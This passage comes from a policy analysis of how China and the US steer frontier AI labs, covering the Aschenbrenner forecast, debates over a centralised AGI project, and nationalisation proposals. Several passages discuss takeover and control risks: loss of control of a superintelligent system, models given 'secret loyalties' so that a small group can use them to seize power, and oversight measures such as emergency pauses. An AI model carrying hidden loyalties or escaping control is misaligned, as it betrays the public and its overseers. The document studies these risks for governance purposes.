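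The Cairo Review argues instead that Beijing steers the firms without seizing them. China's AI industry depends on elite engineers, commercial customers and fast experiments, and a lab that answered mainly to officials could lose all three. The state can also get much of what it wants without a takeover. At DeepSeek, for example, state investors bought in while Liang kept control.

Most of the disagreement about state control of Chinese AI labs disappears when each type of decision is considered separately. Officials have strong control over releases within China, foreign ownership and, increasingly, the transfer of technology abroad. There is much less evidence that they choose the labs' research projects or staff. The phrase "nationalised in all but name" is therefore a better description of the limits on a lab leaving China than of its daily work.

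Military use is harder to judge. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry. But in June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported Chinese military and intelligence operations. The official gave no public proof. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so the armed forces could use the models without the company's help.

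### When Beijing might go further

The Cairo Review names five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures:

1. A lab becomes strategically indispensable but resists state guidance.
2. A model causes a major safety or political incident.
3. War or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to compute.
4. American or allied labs cross a dangerous capability threshold while China depends on private firms whose incentives differ from the state's.
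5. The state loses control of compute, for example because labs rely on foreign clouds or foreign capital.

Even then, according to the journal, tighter licensing, compulsory government access and controlled allocation of compute would probably come before any formal takeover. Only the third and fourth conditions directly concern a foreign rival. A domestic scandal or a defiant founder could also lead to stricter measures, so such measures alone would not confirm the rivalry hypothesis.

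The fourth condition may already have been partly met. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* cites Reuters sources as saying that Chinese officials feared the United States would use Anthropic's Mythos model to find software vulnerabilities and exploit them against China. Beijing considered export limits but did not seize a lab, which fits the journal's prediction.

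### Why the two governments want stakes

By mid-2026 the Chinese and American governments were both considering stakes in AI labs, but Zhang (2026) thinks they had different motives. In *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different*, Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, warns that the American plans to share AI profits with the public could make the government reluctant to regulate a company it partly owned, or to let it fail.

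One writer calls the Chinese approach "platform state capitalism". The state runs its technology sector much as a company runs an online marketplace. It attracts firms with subsidies, regulates how they deal with one another and makes it hard for them to leave. The national AI fund, which started in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan, invests across the supply chain. If DeepSeek designs its models for Huawei's chips, developers who use those models have a reason to buy the chips.

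Zhang's theory explains why the state would want a stake in DeepSeek, but not whether the stake changes what the company does. She says herself that DeepSeek was already working closely with Huawei before the fund's investment was final. The contrast with Washington is also less sharp if the comparison includes the US stake in Intel, which officials justified partly by the need for domestic chipmaking.

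She argues that critics are wrong to dismiss Chinese state investment as wasteful, although earlier chip funds suffered from corruption. The results are still uncertain. Wang cites a figure of roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies that closed or deregistered within two years in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Many closures are normal in a young industry, but they also suggest that money has been arriving faster than firms can use it.

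### Before and after the chip restrictions

The United States imposed broad export controls on advanced chips to China in October 2022. If rivalry drives state control, China should have tightened its control of AI firms after that date.

| Control | Before October 2022 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Recommendation algorithms, from March 2022 | Generative AI, August 2023 |
| Foreign takeovers | Security-review rules, January 2021 | Manus deal blocked, April 2026 |
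| Technology exports | Some algorithms, 2020 | 23 AI technologies proposed, October 2026 |
| State finance | Chip fund, 2014 | National AI fund, early 2025 |
| Computing capacity | National network of data-centre hubs, February 2022 | Plan for clusters and national dispatch, March 2026 |
| Travel | State personnel | Staff of private AI firms, 2025 to 2026 |

Nearly all the instruments existed before the chip controls, and officials later extended them to AI. Rivalry could still be a cause, because it is older than the controls. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* notes that Beijing added algorithms to its export list in 2020, after the first Trump administration had threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business. Registration, by contrast, grew out of the party's long-standing control of information, and the government would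 probably have wanted it even without a foreign rival.

The strictest limits on leaving China came more than three years after the chip controls, when Chinese labs had something valuable to lose. DeepSeek's R1 model had shown in January 2025 that Chinese labs could compete with American labs, and the Manus sale had shown that an American company could buy a Chinese lab's product. Commercial success therefore helps to explain the timing, although officials would have worried less about a sale to a friendly country.

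The Chinese government eased some of its coercion of firms while the rivalry with the United States intensified. Its campaign against big internet companies was harshest from late 2020 to 2022 and wound down in 2023, the year Washington tightened its controls on chip exports. In 2025 China passed a law to protect private business. A weak economy explains this easing better than relations with Washington do. The campaign was mostly about finance, monopoly and data, so it is only indirect evidence about AI, but it contradicts the idea that state control over firms rises steadily with rivalry.

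American policy has also made Chinese labs more dependent on the state, without any decision by Beijing. Wang reports that the foreign-backed share of Chinese venture deals by value fell from 54.8 per cent in 2018 to about 20 per cent in 2023. US limits on investment in Chinese AI, announced in August 2023, sped up foreign investors' withdrawal, and state funds helped to fill the gap.

### Does each side misread the other?

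The Cairo Review warns that each government may mistake the other's partial controls for full militarisation. It reports that Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and Anthropic's placement of engineers at the National Security Agency as proof that Washington will not let a private lab's values stand in the way of national security. American analysts draw a similar conclusion from China's steering of its AI firms. Each government could respond by bringing its own labs closer to the state, which would give the other side new evidence.

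Each side may have real grounds for concern but could overestimate how far the other's government controls its AI firms. If Anthropic's engineers are helping with cyber operations against China, as the journal says, Beijing has good reason to worry about them. But it would be wrong to conclude that Washington commands the labs, since Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and won one of its two court cases. Beijing does restrict researchers' travel, but Americans would be wrong to infer from this that the army directs their research.

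The order of events in 2026 is consistent with a spiral. The June restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. Over the following weeks, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. The October export proposal came next, and four days later Washington banned DeepSeek from government agencies, according to headlines in The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race*.

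Both governments may also have been reacting to the same danger rather than to each other. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*, says China will have to accept that some models eventually become dangerous. The commerce ministry gave a similar reason in October, warning that hostile groups could use AI to attack critical infrastructure. But attackers can also use a model through an API, which the draft would still allow. This exemption is compatible with the ministry's stated reason, because a provider can monitor its own servers for misuse, but it is at least as consistent with wanting to protect valuable technology.

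The October proposal also came while the two countries were making progress in talks on AI safety and on a channel for reporting incidents, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. An analyst quoted there sees the proposal as a response to Western technology restrictions. Internal Chinese documents could show whether officials saw it that way, but none are public. There is therefore stronger evidence that each side cites the other's conduct than that either would have left its own labs alone if the other had acted differently.

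## The argument over a single state-run AI project

Neither the United States nor China had merged its AI labs into one state project by December 2026. Some writers predict that the United States will do so, while others argue about whether it should. These claims need to be assessed separately, because a merger could be inevitable and still be a mistake.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known forecast in June 2024. In Situational Awareness' *The Project*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028. He presented this as a description of what would happen, though he also called the project the only sane option. His argument has five premises, and each has drawn or invites a reply:

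1. *AI will soon become superintelligent*, meaning much smarter than humans. Aschenbrenner expected AI to start automating office work widely by 2027 or 2028 and to reach superintelligence by 2030. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also expect rapid progress, but note that it could stall if better models need more compute than the United States has, or if AI systems that do AI research speed it up less than expected.

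2. *Superintelligence will decide wars.* Aschenbrenner thought a lead of a few months could be decisive. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that this requires a very sudden leap in capability and a way to defeat nuclear deterrence. If progress is gradual, rivals can keep up.

3. *Officials will realise this and act.* Aschenbrenner's analogy is Covid. In early 2020 many officials dismissed the virus, and within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10 per cent of gross domestic product. But the analogy supports sudden spending better than it supports a single project, since Washington paid several competing companies to develop vaccines.

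4. *Private labs cannot handle superintelligence.* Aschenbrenner argued that they could not keep out Chinese spies, that no chief executive should command such a weapon, and that competition would make labs neglect safety. The researchers Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar answer that the government could secure and regulate several labs without merging them (Davidson and Hadshar).

5. *The government will therefore bring the work together under its own direction.* Aschenbrenner expected the labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. Davidson and Hadshar reply that governments can be heavily involved in a technology through contracts and partnerships with several firms.

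The argument is weakest where it moves from government involvement to merging AI projects into one. Armies depend on electricity and steel, but the US government didn't put either industry into a secret project. It bought what it needed and kept only the last steps of making a weapon secret. AI could work the same way if most of its military value comes from combining a general model with classified data and tools. It would be more like a nuclear weapon if a rival could get most of the benefit by stealing a copy of the model.

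One of Aschenbrenner's own examples also counts against a merger. He notes that the B-29 bomber cost more than the Manhattan Project, and Boeing, a private company, made it.

Rising costs might force AI projects to merge without any government decision. Davidson and Hadshar doubt this, because two competing projects can both survive if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it. They take more seriously the possibility that one lab automates its research and leaves the others far behind. Even then, they suggest, the government could make the leading lab sell cheap access to its models, or sell rival labs the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model.

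The forecast is also vague about what would make it correct. Aschenbrenner said the project need not involve literal nationalisation and might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Cheng and Katzke's gradual soft nationalisation could lead to much the same arrangement. The predictions that could clearly be proved wrong are the merger of the labs and the move to a secure site.

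### The Commission's proposal and the record to 2026

Aschenbrenner expected Washington to start asking in about 2026 or 2027 whether it needed an AGI Manhattan Project. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed one much sooner. In November 2024 it recommended that Congress "establish and fund" a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

The recommendation had no legal force. A month later Katzke and Futerman wrote that the idea was gaining influence but had not yet significantly changed military or industrial policy. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan with the tagline "Winning the Race". According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), the plan was a strategy to build AI infrastructure faster, and the administration also decided to let Nvidia resume selling certain chips to China. These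 were weaker than Nvidia's best chips, but a government that believed it was racing for a decisive weapon would have had good reason to withhold them too.

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that applies AI to scientific research. He borrowed the Commission's analogy, comparing the programme's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but the programme did not merge the labs or take over the development of frontier models.

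Aschenbrenner was broadly right that Washington would become more anxious around 2026. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, and the White House created the Super Intelligence Force. But in December the leading labs were still separate companies, and most of the money for AI came from the private sector rather than Congress. The Pentagon had also barred Anthropic from its systems, which would make little sense if the aim was to combine the leading labs.

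His deadline is 2028, so the forecast could still come true. In March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said nationalisation did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Altman has an interest in the outcome, but he talks to the officials who would make the decision.

### Keeping the weights safe

The RAND Corporation grades the security of model weights from level 1 to level 5. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no company had reached level 3, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping a determined state requires level 4 or 5.

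Belfield writes that security rules might require staff to work in cramped, windowless rooms without their own phones, ask permission to attend conferences abroad, and answer questions about their finances, sex lives and drug use. A lab that adopted such rules on its own would probably lose researchers to its competitors. Some rules, such as excluding non-citizens, could also be illegal without a government mandate.

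This is a strong argument for government help with security, but the government could impose the same rules on every frontier lab. A single project would also leave fewer systems to defend. But Davidson and Hadshar point out that a very large project would have many employees and buildings to protect, and that China would try harder to break in, perhaps before the defences were ready. They think a merger would do more to keep model weights from terrorists and weaker states than from China. Strict rules could also drive researchers away, as the British state found when it lost engineers from Power Jets.

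Katzke and Futerman add that good security may provoke an attack. Rivals will keep pace with the project if their spies can get into it, but a frightened rival that is shut out may attack it instead. A project concentrated in a few places is also easier to destroy.

### Less racing between American labs

Competing labs have a reason to release models before they have tested them properly. Merging them into one project would end that competition and could allow more time for testing. Davidson and Hadshar accept this but expect the effect to be smaller than it first appears. Teams within one project can still race each other, and regulation could slow several labs at once. Competition also helps safety, since labs check one another's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

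Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that a merger would also worsen the race between the United States and China. A bigger lead would give the United States time to slow down at the most dangerous stage, when AI is passing from human level to superintelligence. But China might respond by merging its own labs, and American leaders who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to pause.

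Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with extinction risk from AI, compare a US national project with light regulation of private labs. They rate the risk of misuse, for example by terrorists, as low under a national project and high under light regulation. They rate the risk of war as high under a national project and medium under light regulation, and the risk of losing control of AI as high under both.

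The ratings are judgements. Barnett and Scher prefer an international halt to either arrangement, but they acknowledge that a national project would make a halt easier to organise, because the government would have fewer developers to stop.

### A lead over China

Pooling the labs' chips would let one project train larger models than any lab could alone, but its rate of progress would also depend on how well it was run. Davidson and Hadshar warn of bureaucracy and less innovation. One reader of their essay added that research speed depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and debugging, and that a single project would probably be run less well than the best of several competing companies. Pooling helps most if scale is the main constraint.

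A lead could also be less useful if other countries stopped relying on American AI. In UMass Amherst's *Trump administration quarrel with Anthropic helps justify argument for AI sovereignty*, Ethan Zuckerman argues that Washington's treatment of Anthropic has led some governments to consider building their own AI on Chinese open-source code. A state-run project might worry those governments more.

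Katzke and Futerman make a more basic objection. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They then argue that anyone who believes this should be afraid of racing, for three reasons:

- *War:* China and Russia would see the American project as a threat to their nuclear deterrents and might attack its data centres before it succeeded.
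- *Loss of control:* A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its own developers if they lost control of it. The sudden leap needed for a decisive advantage would also leave little time for testing.
- *Concentrated power:* The few people in charge of the system could dominate their own country as well as foreign ones.

The United States could avoid the risk of war if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then they would not be racing, so it would have no reason to race either. It could try to hide the project, but the data centres would be too big to conceal. Its rivals might also hold back from war because they expected to win the race, but the race would then have to be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

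Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a *trust dilemma*, in which each prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

These numbers imply how much trust is needed. Let p be the probability that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so a state should hold back if:

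10p > p + 1, or p > 1/9

A state would therefore hold back if it thought there was more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival would too. But this threshold depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that value is 9 instead of 2, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. If the value is above 10, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, which is a *prisoner's dilemma*.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how bad it would be to win. Someone who thinks that engineers can control superintelligence, and that American institutions can control the engineers, will value winning highly and see a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's own example shows how a race could still seem rational. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers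 Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build its system.

Even a strong preference for mutual restraint is useful only if each state can check on the other. Katzke and Futerman think such checks are feasible while training requires data centres large enough for satellites to see, but they accept that checking would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites.

Their argument is against a race to superintelligence, not against state ownership as such. A state project that foreign inspectors could visit might even help with an agreement, since they would have only one organisation to watch. Their criticism applies much more strongly to the Commission's proposal, because its stated purpose was to race.

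### Public accountability

Aschenbrenner argues that democracies put elected governments in charge of their armed forces and should do the same with superintelligence. He says that courts, legislatures and officers' duty to refuse illegal orders have long restrained governments, whereas the AI labs' special governance arrangements failed at their first test. He recognises that the Manhattan Project was a poor model of accountability, because Congress as a whole did not know about it, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the leaders of an AI project.

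Davidson and Hadshar fear that the project would overwhelm these restraints. No rival lab would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and the project would work closely with the president. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models, so the public might have weaker AI than the government. A small group could give the models *secret loyalties*, meaning hidden tendencies to serve that group's interests, and then use the models to seize power. This risk is the main reason they conclude, with considerable uncertainty, that centralisation is "probably net bad".

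Private labs concentrate power too, and one of them might come to dominate the rest. Davidson and Hadshar reply that competitors restrain a company whether or not it wants them to, whereas a government can change the rules it sets for its own project. This reply is persuasive only while several labs stay close to the frontier.

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralised project safer, without taking a position on whether to centralise. She proposes seven safety features, based partly on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. They include a board of technical experts that Congress would empower to block the training of new models, and predetermined risk levels at which work must stop. Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. Separate teams would audit the project, estimate the risk of catastrophe, prepare for diplomatic crises and develop ways to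 verify international agreements. The project would also limit the authority it gave to AI systems doing research.

One of her models for reporting dangers is CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, it cut the time critical information took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Fast reporting helps only if someone is willing to act on it, so she also wants project leaders to stay open to abandoning the rush to AGI if they cannot make it safe.

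These features address many ways a well-meaning project could go wrong. They are less reliable against leaders who want power for themselves, because a president who controlled the project could try to replace the board or ignore it. Davidson and Hadshar suggest giving the project less power from the start. It could be limited to safety tests and the first stage of training, and required to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access.

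### An allied partnership

Belfield proposes that the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies develop frontier AI together. His main analogy is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allied governments and private contractors. Allies paid different shares and received different levels of access. The programme ran far over budget and behind schedule.

The partnership would begin with one jointly funded cluster and one frontier model. If these went well, it would build bigger clusters, absorb the remaining private and national projects, and seek agreements with rival states. Washington would make the final decisions, but allies could object or leave. Belfield thinks the allies' involvement would reassure China, since an American president would find it hard to plan a surprise attack without them noticing.

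Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects against one another on seven qualities:

| Project | Best of the three on | Second on | Worst on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Feasibility | Avoiding hostile races, keeping the peace, resisting misuse | Legitimacy, security, safety |
| One national government | Security | Legitimacy, safety, feasibility | Avoiding hostile races, keeping the peace, resisting misuse |
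| Allied partnership | Legitimacy, safety, avoiding hostile races, keeping the peace, resisting misuse | Security | Feasibility |

Belfield ranks the allied project first on five of the seven qualities, but he offers these rankings as a contribution to an open debate. Counting first places would also be misleading, because the other qualities matter only if the project happens.

One of his practical arguments has held up better than another since 2024. Allies still control essential parts of the chip supply chain, which gives Washington a reason to include them. He also expected costs to grow so large that governments would want to share them, but companies have so far been willing to pay.

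### The political positions of 2026

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, August 2026) proposes public ownership as a response to business failure. It argues that the labs may never make a lasting profit, because models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors that are only slightly worse. Under the proposal, if investors give up on the two companies, the government would turn their research teams into national laboratories and run their computing operations like water or electricity utilities. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI labs.

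If free models are nearly as good, it is less clear why the public needs to take over these two companies. Schneier and Sanders answer that the scientists and engineers are valuable even if the shares are not. But their proposal would bring pay into line with the civil service and let dissatisfied staff leave, so the government could lose the people it most wanted to keep.

Spencer Ackerman wants the government to act without waiting for the companies to fail. Some readers took his October column as a call for a bailout, so he clarified his position three days later in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026). He says the owners should get nothing, calls the matter a "sovereignty question" and names the Defense Production Act as the law to use.

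The Act is poorly suited to this because it no longer lets officials requisition property. The Constitution also requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes. Belfield notes that technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, so a seizure could hurt many ordinary savers as well as the billionaires Ackerman has in mind.

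In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim makes a more moderate version of the argument about private power. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal body that supplies electricity, grew partly out of a dam that President Wilson began during the First World War to power explosives production. Congress later refused to lease the dam to Henry Ford, and the TVA expanded public control of power in the region. The wartime project became a peacetime public utility for reasons that had little to do with a foreign enemy.

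Writing for the R Street Institute, Thierer rejects outright nationalisation, government shareholdings and profit-sharing partnerships. He argues that markets reveal which ideas work, and that a government with a stake in AI companies would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support. He would deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and general regulation.

Thierer's objection applies well to a single project, where officials would have to choose. It applies less well to small stakes that give the government no control, such as its holding in Intel, though even a passive shareholder has a financial reason to favour its own company.

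The positions differ in how much they depend on rivalry with China:

| Position | What it favours | Role of rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission | A state-funded race to AGI | The main reason |
| Aschenbrenner | A merged national effort, probably through contracts | Central, alongside safety and democratic control |
| Belfield | An allied partnership | One reason for a lead, and a danger to reduce |
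| Schneier and Sanders | Public ownership of failed labs | None |
| Ackerman | Seizure without payment | None |
| Thierer | No state ownership | A minor reason against it, since control may harm competitiveness |

Ackerman, Schneier and Sanders, the writers who most want the state to own AI companies, do not base their case on China. Aschenbrenner and Belfield do worry about a foreign rival, but both would let private firms keep a large role. If the rivalry eased, the case for a merged project would therefore weaken, but the main arguments for public ownership would not.
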